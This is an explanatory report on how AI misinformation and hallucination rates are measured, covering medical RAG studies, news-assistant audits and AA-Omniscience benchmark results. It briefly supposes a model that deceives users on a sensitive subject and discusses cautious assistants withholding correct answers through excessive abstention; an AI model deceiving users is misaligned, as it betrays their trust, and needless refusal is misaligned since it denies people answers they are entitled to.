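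The weights cover types of question, such as comparisons and counts. Yang and colleagues weighted the five subject areas equally because the mix of subjects varied greatly between uses. A company can find its own weights by sorting a sample of real questions into types. If half of the real questions are about leave but only 50 of the 1,000 test questions are, the weighted rate will depend heavily on those 50 answers, so the company should first write more test questions about leave.

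## What rates have been found in medicine, news and other real uses?

In studies of real uses, researchers marked anywhere from none to more than half of the answers as wrong. Much of this variation comes from what they counted as wrong and which questions they asked.

### Cancer information in Japan

*Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, 2025) compared six chatbots on 62 Japanese-language questions that a patient or relative might ask. Two answered from the Cancer Information Service, a website that medical professionals write and review for Japan's National Cancer Center. Two answered from top-ranked Google results, and two had no documents. In each pair, one ran on GPT-4 and the other on the older GPT-3.5.

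The cancer website has answers to 31 of the questions. The researchers based the other 31 on posts to a public question-and-answer forum, after confirming that the website did not cover them. With every question, they told the chatbot to say it didn't know rather than make up an answer.

One researcher graded the replies and consulted a physician about ambiguous ones. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained an invented name, incorrect information or an unsupported claim that could cause medical harm. These are the results for all 62 questions:

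| Documents | Model | Answers without a hallucination | Answers with a hallucination | Abstentions | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website | GPT-4 | 22 (35.5%) | 0 (0%) | 40 (64.5%) | 0% |
| Cancer website | GPT-3.5 | 28 (45.2%) | 2 (3.2%) | 32 (51.6%) | 6.7% |
| Google results | GPT-4 | 22 (35.5%) | 8 (12.9%) | 32 (51.6%) | 26.7% |
| Google results | GPT-3.5 | 36 (58.1%) | 14 (22.6%) | 12 (19.4%) | 28.0% |
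| None | GPT-4 | 39 (62.9%) | 23 (37.1%) | 0 (0%) | 37.1% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 37 (59.7%) | 25 (40.3%) | 0 (0%) | 40.3% |

GPT-4 gave 22 answers without hallucinations with each source, but with Google results it also gave eight that contained a hallucination. An evaluator who counted only the answers without hallucinations would have rated the two chatbots equally.

The table does not give accuracy, because the answers without a hallucination are not all correct. The researchers called 35 of them "unclear". For example, when someone asked which hospital in Sapporo to choose for bile duct cancer, one reply said that the city has hospitals that treat it. The two chatbots without documents answered the same question with a list that included a nonexistent hospital.

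#### False answers or unanswered questions

Both chatbots that used the cancer website abstained on all 31 questions it does not cover. GPT-4 also abstained on nine of the 31 questions it covers, while GPT-3.5 abstained on one. GPT-3.5 therefore gave eight more answers, of which two contained hallucinations.

The value of those eight answers depends on the penalty for a wrong one. If every answer without a hallucination counts as right, the GPT-3.5 chatbot scores higher when the penalty is below 3 points, and the GPT-4 chatbot scores higher when it is above 3. A penalty above 3 seems easy to justify for advice about cancer. Better search might remove the need to choose, since the researchers suspect that faults in the search step or in how they had stored the pages caused some of the needless abstentions.

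#### What web search changed

Web search helped most on the questions that the cancer website covers. On those questions, GPT-4 gave 12 false answers without documents and 2 with Google results. On the other 31 questions, GPT-4's false answers fell only from 11 to 6, and GPT-3.5's rose from 10 to 11. When asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, both chatbots with Google results named the turkey tail, a claim without good evidence.

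Nishisako and colleagues suggest that some of the web pages contained misinformation, but they did not check the pages. It is therefore unclear how often a chatbot repeated errors from the pages and how often it misread accurate ones.

When given Google results, GPT-4 had a much lower misinformation rate than GPT-3.5 (12.9 against 22.6 per cent), almost entirely because it abstained more often. When the models did answer, their error rates were almost the same.

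#### How far to trust the figures

GPT-4 made no errors in the 22 answers it gave from the cancer website, but with such a small sample, its true error rate when answering could still be about 13 per cent. The researchers also work for the centre that runs the website, and they chose half of the questions because the website answers them.

Nishisako and colleagues count both clearly incorrect statements and confident claims without medical evidence as hallucinations. They report that about two-thirds of the hallucinations were clearly incorrect, so counting only false statements would give lower rates.

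The study's abstract gives rates of 6 and 10 per cent for the chatbots with Google results, but these cover only the 31 questions that the cancer website answers. For all 62 questions, the rates were about twice as high.

### Stroke guidelines in Germany

*Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Vach, Gliem and colleagues, 2025) examines answers intended for doctors. The team split two German guidelines, one on narrowed neck arteries and one on acute stroke, into 770 passages. For each of 85 questions, the search step gave the model the five passages closest in meaning. A neuroradiologist and a neurologist graded the answers without knowing which model had written them, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

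| Model | Correct | Inaccurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without documents | 20.0% | 47.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with retrieval | 57.6% | 27.1% | 15.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B with retrieval | 56.5% | 25.9% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with retrieval | 64.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieval | 70.6% | 18.8% | 10.6% |

Retrieval nearly tripled GPT-4o-mini's correct answers and cut its wrong ones from 28 to 13. The gain in correct answers was statistically significant, but the drop in wrong answers was not significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons.

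The "wrong" column can overstate the misinformation rate, because the experts used that grade for answers that were critically incomplete or failed to address the question, as well as for false or dangerous ones. An abstention such as "The guideline passages do not say" would probably count as wrong. If five of GPT-4o-mini's 13 wrong answers with retrieval had been abstentions, for example, its misinformation rate would have been 9.4 per cent instead of 15.3.

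The "inaccurate" grade creates the opposite problem because it includes answers with minor errors as well as incomplete answers that may contain nothing false. The true misinformation rate could therefore be above or below the share marked wrong. A separate grade for abstentions would have removed much of this uncertainty.

The researchers also traced the 50 wrong answers that the four models gave with retrieval. In 40 cases, the search did not supply the necessary information. For instance, it confused two operations on the neck artery, or returned a table that conversion to text had made unreadable. In eight cases, the models misread adequate passages or went beyond them, and in two the question was ambiguous. Claude made no reasoning errors, so a better model would have prevented few of its wrong answers.

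In a separate test with 384 questions, the search method that Vach and colleagues had used found the right passage 74.7 per cent of the time. A simple keyword search found it 82 per cent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. A language model had written each question from the passage that answers it, so the questions may have shared more words with the passages than a doctor's own questions would, which favours keyword search.

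Both medical studies tested only models that are now old, so their rates are weak evidence about current products. The effect of the documents is more likely to last, because a newer model still can't report what is in a guideline if the search doesn't find the passage.

### What "45 per cent of answers had problems" means

The best-known figure about AI and news comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC coordinated the study with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 core questions, with instructions to use each broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

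Journalists graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. That figure includes problems with sourcing, context and opinion as well as inaccuracies, so Gizmodo's headline about assistants getting news wrong 45 per cent of the time misdescribed it.

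Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. These figures overlap because an answer can have several problems. Overall, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem, so 25 per cent had significant problems only in areas other than accuracy. The journalists therefore found no significant inaccuracy in more than half of the answers that had a significant problem.

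Poor sourcing matters even when the answer is correct. If an assistant correctly tells an employee that parental leave is 80 days but links to the page on sick leave, the employee can't check the answer. This is a serious fault, but it doesn't misinform the employee about their leave.

Some answers had both kinds of fault. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact, altered a quotation and linked to another news organisation's video, which contained none of the information.

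Gemini also raised the overall figure substantially. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24 per cent. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant problem would have been about 34 per cent.

Some of the questions have no reference answer. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 40 per cent of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An evaluator can check the number of host countries, but an answer about Orbán could be unfair or one-sided without stating anything false.

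#### The closest figure to a misinformation rate

The 20 per cent for significant accuracy problems is the most relevant figure. It differs from a misinformation rate because it includes altered quotations and leaves out errors that the journalists considered less serious. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 core and additional questions, or about 0.5 per cent, so including refusals in the denominator makes almost no difference.

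The refusal rate had been 3 per cent in an earlier BBC study. Over the same period, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests fell from 51 to 37 per cent. Comparing the earlier 51 per cent with the international 45 per cent would understate the improvement, because the international figure includes other countries and languages.

Results also varied between broadcasters. The German international broadcaster DW found significant problems in 53 per cent of the answers it graded, and accuracy problems in 29 per cent. Broadcasters graded an average of only about 120 core answers each, and some journalists may have been stricter than others, so the difference does not prove that the assistants were worse for DW's audience.

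The broadcasters have an interest in the subject, since they also use their report to ask for more control over how AI companies use their content. This does not invalidate the grades, but it is another reason to look at the separate categories. The EBU and BBC's companion toolkit lists faults as varied as an overconfident tone, the wrong credit for a syndicated story, and a refusal to answer a legitimate question, which is an abstention rather than misinformation.

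### Other headline figures about news

In a 2026 study, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Of the answers about elections, 90 per cent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and a smaller share, nearly 36 per cent, contained a factual error.

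Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports an error rate of about 30 per cent across all topics. ChatGPT had at least one error in 9 per cent of its answers, Gemini in 25 per cent, Claude in 41 per cent and Grok in 43 per cent. These rates are per answer and include small mistakes, such as a wrong date. Forum AI graded the answers with language models it had calibrated against experts.

In a test published in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked AI search tools to identify news articles from extracts. Reports about AI search still cite the results. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries, 28 per cent completely correctly and 57 per cent completely wrongly. Perplexity had the lowest share of wrong answers, at 37 per cent. Finding the source of a quotation is a different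 task from answering a question about the news, so these older rates are more useful as history than as an estimate of what users receive now.

#### Questions chosen because they are difficult

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots only on claims it has already found to be false. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that were spreading online in January 2026. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 per cent of the time.

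This measures how well chatbots resist known falsehoods, so it can't be applied to all questions about the news. If one question in 50 concerned such a falsehood, a 28 per cent failure rate would add only about 0.6 percentage points to the overall misinformation rate.

Results also depend on which claims and products are tested. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes another test, by NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR, with questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and spread them uncritically less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A single figure for "AI" would hide this difference between chatbots and summaries, although both write answers from web pages.

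### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these studies test each question once or over a short period. The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 of these questions, from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

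Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated policies or figures as current, and several described a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied to all of it. Such an answer may be true for a user in England but false for one in Scotland, so evaluators need to specify the place as well as the date in the reference answer.

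In a handful of cases, the chatbots also failed on consistency because their answers changed materially over time. A test on a single day can therefore miss an error that users would see on another day. When a chatbot searches the live web, its answer may change because the model's wording varies or because the search finds different pages, and daily testing captures both effects.

Full Fact (2026) examined false claims and fake images circulating online. Several chatbots gave misinformation about them both before and after the charity published its own articles, so some of the false answers came when the correct information was already on the web.

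#### Does web search help with fact-checking?

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a larger test of the same problem, in which 15 models tried to predict the ratings that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had given to more than 6,000 claims. The models did poorly even with web search, which helped only moderately although PolitiFact's articles were online. Giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries more than tripled their average score.

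The summaries came from the organisation whose ratings the models had to predict, so the models were nearly given the answers. The result shows that they could use the right document when they had it, but that web search often didn't help them as much. Similarly, in the Japanese cancer study, a reviewed website led to far fewer false answers than Google results did.

The Stanford score comes from a test in which models had to choose from six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". A model that called a false claim "mostly false" would lose marks even though the user would have been warned, so this score is not a misinformation rate either.

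### Law and finance

Errors about legal rights can cost people money. When the UK consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools about cancelled and delayed flights, Copilot misleadingly said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund, and Meta's assistant gave the wrong timings and amounts for compensation. These examples don't show how often such errors occur.

*AgenticFinBench* provides a clearer measurement for finance. The best set-up produced a hallucinated claim in two of 230 responses and the worst in about 108, so a single rate for "AI in finance" would be of little use to a company choosing between set-ups.

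### The studies side by side

The table below gives wrong answers as a share of all questions where possible. A dash means no comparable share is available. The last column gives the main reason each figure is not directly comparable with the others.

| Study and system | Right | Wrong | Abstained | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nishisako and colleagues: GPT-4 with cancer website | At most 35.5% | 0% | 64.5% | The website does not cover half of the questions |
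| The same study: GPT-4 with Google results | At most 35.5% | 12.9% | 51.6% | "Wrong" includes claims without medical evidence |
| The same study: GPT-4 without documents | At most 62.9% | 37.1% | 0% | As above |
| Vach and colleagues: GPT-4o-mini with retrieval | 57.6% | 15.3% | Not separated | "Wrong" may include abstentions, and another 27.1% are "inaccurate" |
| The same study: GPT-4o-mini without documents | 20.0% | 32.9% | Not separated | As above, with 47.1% "inaccurate" |
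| EBU and BBC: four news assistants | — | About 20% | About 0.5% | Includes altered quotations and leaves out less serious errors |
| Forum AI: four chatbots, all news topics | — | About 30% | — | One small error makes the whole answer wrong |
| NewsGuard: 11 chatbots | — | More than 28% | — | Every question concerns a known false claim |
| Tow Center: ChatGPT Search | 28% | 57% | 0% | The task was to identify articles, and the other 15% were partly right |
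| *AgenticFinBench*: 18 financial set-ups | — | 0.9–47% | — | Leaves out false claims copied from sources |

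## What does a low misinformation rate show, and what does it not show?

In the cancer study, the chatbot with the lowest misinformation rate, 0 per cent, abstained on almost two-thirds of the questions. A low rate can mean that a system has the right answers, that it identifies which of its answers are doubtful, or just that it answers few questions. These possibilities differ greatly in how useful they make the system, and the rate alone does not show which one applies.

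### Abstaining at random or when unsure

Suppose an assistant answers all of 1,000 test questions and gets 850 right and 150 wrong. Its developer wants fewer false answers and makes it abstain on 400 questions. The result depends on which 400:

| What the assistant does | Right | Wrong | Misinformation rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 850 | 150 | 15% | 15% |
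| Abstains on 400 at random | 510 | 90 | 9% | 15% |
| Abstains on the 400 it is least sure of | 585 | 15 | 1.5% | 2.5% |

If an assistant declines to answer 40 per cent of questions at random, its misinformation rate falls from 15 to 9 per cent, but each answer it gives is as likely to be false as before. A search service that fails on 40 per cent of requests has much the same effect.

Random abstention is never the best policy under the scoring rule that deducts *k* points for each wrong answer. Abstaining on a random 400 of the 1,000 questions multiplies the total score by 0.6, on average. This lowers a positive score, and if the score is negative, abstaining on everything would be better. Abstaining on the 400 least certain answers loses 265 right answers and prevents 135 wrong ones, so it raises the score when *k* is more than about 2.

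### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve shows how reliable a system's answers are at every level of caution. Evaluators have the system answer every question, and they record its confidence in each answer. They sort the answers from most to least confident, then calculate the error rate among the top 20 per cent, the top 40 per cent and so on. The curve plots this error rate (the "risk") on the vertical axis against the share of answers kept (the "coverage") on the horizontal axis.

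For the assistant above, the points on the curve might be:

| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate when answering | Misinformation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 850 | 150 | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 740 | 60 | 7.5% | 6% |
| 60% | 585 | 15 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 396 | 4 | 1% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 199 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

If the assistant's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the curve would be a flat line at 15 per cent. The further the curve drops below that line as coverage falls, the better the assistant is at identifying its doubtful answers. The misinformation rate at any point is the coverage multiplied by the risk.

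A developer can also use the curve to decide how cautious the assistant should be. Reducing coverage from 80 to 60 per cent loses 155 right answers and avoids 45 wrong ones, or 3.4 right answers lost for each wrong one avoided. Reducing it from 60 to 40 per cent loses 189 and avoids 11, a ratio of about 17. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, the developer should make the first reduction but not the second.

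A published misinformation rate usually describes a single point on the curve of misinformation against coverage. Suppose this assistant has a rate of 1.5 per cent at 60 per cent coverage, which would rise to 6 per cent at 80 per cent coverage. A rival with a rate of 4 per cent at 80 per cent coverage would have the higher published rate, even though it gives fewer wrong answers when both systems attempt the same share of questions. Comparing systems at equal coverage, as Joren and colleagues did with two methods of abstaining, avoids mistaking greater caution for greater reliability. Curves can cross, so the comparison should use roughly the coverage that the organisation expects to need.

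Many commercial products don't report their confidence, but evaluators can still measure coverage and error rate at several levels of caution by repeating the test with increasingly strict instructions. Sometimes one test per product is enough to compare them. If product B attempts more questions than product A and a smaller share of its answers is wrong, B could match A's coverage by abstaining at random and would still be more reliable.

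### Claude 4.5 Haiku and its rivals in 2025

The AA-Omniscience benchmark gives models no documents, so it measures what they know from training and how willing they are to admit ignorance. Jackson and colleagues put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to each model and told it in the prompt that admitting a gap is better than giving a wrong answer. These are results for four models at the launch in November 2025:

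| Model | Accuracy | AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" | Misinformation rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

The last two columns, and the 49 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus, are derived from the published figures. The last column excludes partly correct answers.

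Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest "hallucination rate" of the four models, yet more than half of the answers it attempted were wrong, the highest share in the table. That ranking could change if partly correct answers count as attempts that were not wrong. The most cautious of the 36 models tested attempted 42 per cent of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65 per cent. Haiku's right and wrong answers cover only 38 per cent, so it was almost certainly the most cautious model, with partly correct answers to about 4 per cent of the questions. Counting those would lower its error rate when answering to 52 per cent. GPT-5's would be between 49 and 56 per cent, so it could be higher than Haiku's, while Grok 4's would be no higher than about 50 per cent.

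Haiku also does worse than Grok 4 at equal coverage. If Grok 4 had abstained at random until it attempted as few questions as Haiku, it would have given about 19 right answers and 19 wrong ones per hundred questions. Haiku gave 16 right and 22 wrong. Its low "hallucination rate" therefore came from answering seldom rather than from answering more accurately.

Haiku may still have been good at choosing which questions to answer. It is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it would probably have got fewer questions right even if it had answered them all. If that number were 20 in a hundred, getting 16 right while attempting only 42 would be good selection, because attempting 42 at random would have got about eight right. Its risk-coverage curve would show how well it selected, but the published figures give only one point on that curve.

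Because Haiku was more cautious, a user who asked it a hundred of these questions would have received 22 false answers, compared with 39 from Grok 4 and 49 from GPT-5. But when any of the three models did give an answer, there was about an even chance that it was false. Jackson and colleagues intended the questions to be answerable only by experts, so the rates would be much lower for everyday questions.

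At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) said that Anthropic led the overall scores because of low "hallucination rates" and that OpenAI and xAI ranked where they did mainly because of higher accuracy.

### The current standings

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the questions with AA-Omniscience v1.1. The new version removes questions that had become too easy or were already public, revises those that were ambiguous or contained mistakes, and adds new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

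The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and from the results page as it stood on 1 November 2026. Where a page gave only two of a model's figures, the others were calculated from those two. The words in brackets are the reasoning settings.

| Model | Accuracy | AA-Omniscience "hallucination rate" | Misinformation rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
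| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69% | 22% | 24% |

On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest and second-highest accuracy on the test, but it did not give their "hallucination rates".

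Unlike Haiku in 2025, the two Gemini models have low misinformation rates whichever denominator is used. They are usually right when they answer, so their low rates are not only the result of answering less. But they also attempt fewer questions, about 50 per cent for Argon and 63 per cent for Carbon, compared with about 90 per cent for Fable 5.1. Fable might be just as reliable as Argon if it answered only the half of the questions it was surest of, but this cannot be determined from these figures.

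Of the Gemini models, Carbon gives ten more right answers per hundred questions than Argon, and between two and three more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good.

#### The same model with two different rates

When Gemini 4 Argon came out in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model's "hallucination rate" as 15 per cent and its accuracy as 50 per cent. A month later, on v1.1 and at the same reasoning setting, the rate was 4 per cent and the accuracy 48 per cent. The model's wrong answers fell from 7.5 to about 2 per cent of all questions. GPT-6 Astra's "hallucination rate" barely changed over the same period, from 51 to 50 per cent.

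Artificial Analysis does not explain the drop. The corrected questions may be part of the reason. A faulty reference answer can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. If a model makes few real mistakes, these false errors make up a larger share of its counted errors, so correcting the questions would lower its rate proportionally more. Google may also have changed the model between the two tests.

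Secondary reports can also misstate the rate. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that Carbon hallucinated on 4.2 per cent of factual questions, the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45 per cent correctly. Artificial Analysis gives Carbon's rate as 11 per cent, second to Argon's 4 per cent. Voss's figure is probably Argon's, since the description fits that model. The wording is also misleading because the rate is a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all factual questions.

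Anyone who quotes a misinformation rate should check the model's exact name, the benchmark version, the denominator and the reasoning setting. The reasoning setting can change a model's performance substantially. On Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, for instance, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at its maximum.

The lowest rate also depends on which models are compared. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page gave the lowest "hallucination rate" as 17 per cent, for Grok 4.20. Another version listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, at 1 per cent. A model that small can store few of the facts in the test, so it probably abstained on nearly every question.

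### What can be inferred from a low rate?

If the test had enough questions and the grading was sound, a low misinformation rate shows that the system gave few false answers to those questions, with those documents and instructions. Comparing two systems' rates on the same test also shows which gave fewer false answers. An organisation can use the rate as a forecast if its users ask similar questions and the documents stay much the same, but broader conclusions need other evidence.

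A low misinformation rate does not show that a system has more knowledge. Fable 5.1 answered 20 more questions per hundred correctly than Argon, but its misinformation rate was about ten times as high. High coverage with a low rate is much better evidence of knowledge or, in a RAG system, of good documents and good search.

A low misinformation rate also does not show that the documents are accurate. If the company's assistant attempts most questions and rarely gets one wrong, the passages behind those answers are probably accurate, but the test does not check passages that no question touched. The result is more misleading if whoever wrote the test copied the reference answers from the old handbook, because "60 days" then counts as correct. The company would report a low misinformation rate when it had measured faithfulness to an outdated document. Reference answers should come from the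 people who set the policy, not from the files the assistant searches.

The remaining errors may still be serious. Abstention mostly removes low-confidence answers, and a system is usually confident in a figure that a passage states clearly, even if the passage is outdated. Suppose 12 of the assistant's original 150 wrong answers came from the old handbook, and all 12 are among the 15 that remain when it abstains on 400 questions. Their share of the errors rises from 8 per cent to 80 per cent. Employees who have learned to trust the assistant may also check those answers less carefully.

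The misinformation rate is not evidence about a model's honesty, because it counts false answers whatever their cause. A model that sincerely repeats an outdated document can have a high rate. The rate also misses deception on subjects the test doesn't cover, so a model that would deceive users about one sensitive subject can still have a low rate. Abstentions don't prove honesty, since a model may have learned to abstain only because training penalised wrong answers. To investigate intent, researchers would need to establish what the model had reason to believe and whether its answers changed when it stood to gain from a falsehood.

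#### Other subjects and harder questions

Results can differ between subjects. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. All the questions were in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues warn that their grouping of models into more and less reliable types may not hold in other situations or for questions of a different difficulty.

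Scores on the public portion of v1.1 closely match those on the private portion. Artificial Analysis reports an average difference of 0.2 points across 86 models and a correlation of 0.991. But it calibrated the public set to give consistent results, so this agreement is little evidence of how models would score on questions from elsewhere.

How a rate changes on harder questions depends partly on how the system achieved it. Consider two assistants that each answer 3 per cent of questions wrongly:

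| | Assistant that always answers | Assistant that often abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original test | 97% | 60% |
| Share of the remaining questions it answers wrongly | 100% | 7.5% |
| Misinformation rate on the original test | 3% | 3% |
| Accuracy on a harder test | 77% | 40% |
| Misinformation rate on the harder test | 23% | 4.5% |

The calculation assumes that each assistant loses 20 points of accuracy and that its tendency to guess stays the same. That tendency can also change, as Roig found when models received longer documents. But an assistant that already abstains when it lacks the answer is better prepared for questions it can't answer.

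A low overall misinformation rate can conceal a tendency to guess, as it did with Gemini 3 Flash. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that the model had a "hallucination rate" of 91 per cent on AA-Omniscience, although it also tested as highly accurate. Google's product in the comparison by Do Rosario and colleagues ran on the same model and had a misinformation rate of only 3 per cent, but it answered almost every knowledge-gap question. In this case AA-Omniscience, which tests models without documents, gave a better warning than the product's own misinformation rate of how the product would behave on questions outside its collection. One model is too few to show that such warnings are generally reliable.

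#### Later versions

A new version of a model may be more capable and still give more false answers. Carbon was released four weeks after Argon, and its accuracy was 10 points higher, but its misinformation rate was about twice as high. Such rates can also fall. One Google model had a "hallucination rate" of 91 per cent and a later one had 4 per cent, although these figures come from different versions of the test. An organisation should therefore repeat its own test whenever the supplier changes the model, even if the product keeps its name.

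### Is a more cautious system better?

The main argument for caution is that users can see when a model abstains but often can't tell when it is wrong. An employee who reads "I could not find your parental leave entitlement" knows to ask HR, but one who is incorrectly told "60 days" may book the leave. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* suggests that a model that hedges more might be more useful to journalists than one that always answers. Newsrooms have people who can check a fact once they know it is doubtful.

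Software can act on an abstention too. If a model declines to answer from memory, the system can run a search, try another collection or pass the question to a person. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which have little knowledge but low "hallucination rates", may suit systems that use external tools. A confident false answer would give the software no signal that more searching is needed.

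However, a cautious assistant also withholds correct answers. In the example that opens this section's calculations, the assistant abstained on 265 questions that it would have answered correctly. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty of 1 is harsh and consider lowering it to 0.5 in a future version. With the lower penalty, a model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of 0.

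Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the context and any acronyms in a question to search efficiently. If an employee asks about "SPL", a model that doesn't know this means shared parental leave may search for the wrong thing and then abstain, even though the handbook has the answer.

#### Where users go next

An abstention prevents misinformation only if the user does not get a false answer elsewhere. The assistant that abstains on its 400 least certain answers would have got 135 of them (about 34 per cent) wrong. If everyone who receives an abstention tries another source, the total number of false answers falls only if that source is wrong less than 34 per cent of the time on the same questions.

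| What users do with the 400 unanswered questions | False answers from the assistant | False answers from the other source | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask HR, which gets 2% wrong | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Ask a general chatbot, which gets 40% wrong | 15 | 160 | 175 |

If the assistant had answered everything, users would have received 150 false answers. Sending users to the chatbot is worse, although the assistant's own misinformation rate is still 1.5 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is invented, but these are the questions the assistant was least able to answer, and a chatbot without access to the company's files may well do even worse on them.

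CRAG and AA-Omniscience record when a model abstains, but not how often people then give up, ask an expert or accept the next answer they find. A company could find out by surveying staff or following up on a sample of unanswered questions. It can also influence what people do next by having the assistant include an HR contact with each abstention.

#### Abstentions that mislead

Some abstentions contain false information. If a search misses the handbook's page on parental leave, "I could not find your entitlement" is true, but "The handbook does not offer parental leave" is false, and an employee who believes it might not take any leave.

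Hedged guesses cause a similar problem. The AA-Omniscience grading instructions include a question about who first proposed a thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply is an admission of ignorance followed by two possible names, Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet. The right answer is Ginet, and the instructions classify the reply as "not attempted". That is reasonable for a test of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but the reply still gives a user a wrong name alongside the right one.

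Caution is therefore most useful when errors do serious harm and a better source is available, such as a responsive HR department. It is much less useful to someone whose only alternative is a less reliable website. Better search or clearer documents can lower the misinformation rate without this trade-off, because they can turn both errors and abstentions into correct answers.

### What to report with a low rate

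Each of the following helps a reader rule out a different explanation for a low misinformation rate:

| What to report | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and abstention rate | Whether the system achieved the low rate by answering very little |
| Error rate when answering | How far to trust an answer once the system gives one |
| A risk-coverage curve, or results under several instructions | Whether the system is more reliable than a rival or only more cautious |
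| Separate results for answerable and knowledge-gap questions | Whether the rate depends on the documents having nearly every answer |
| Number of wrong answers at each level of severity | Whether the remaining errors are trivial or dangerous |
| Source and date of the reference answers | Whether the test measured truth or agreement with the documents |
| Number of questions, margin of error and grading method | Whether the rate is precise enough to support the comparison |
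| Model version, settings, prompt, documents and test date | Whether the result still applies to the system now in use |

Artificial Analysis follows part of this practice by publishing accuracy and the "hallucination rate" separately. It says its overall Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10 per cent to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucinations.

A company with room for only a short statement about its assistant could write: "In October 2026, the assistant answered 68 per cent of 1,000 staff questions correctly and 10 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 22 per cent. It gave wrong answers to 30 per cent of the questions the handbook did not cover."
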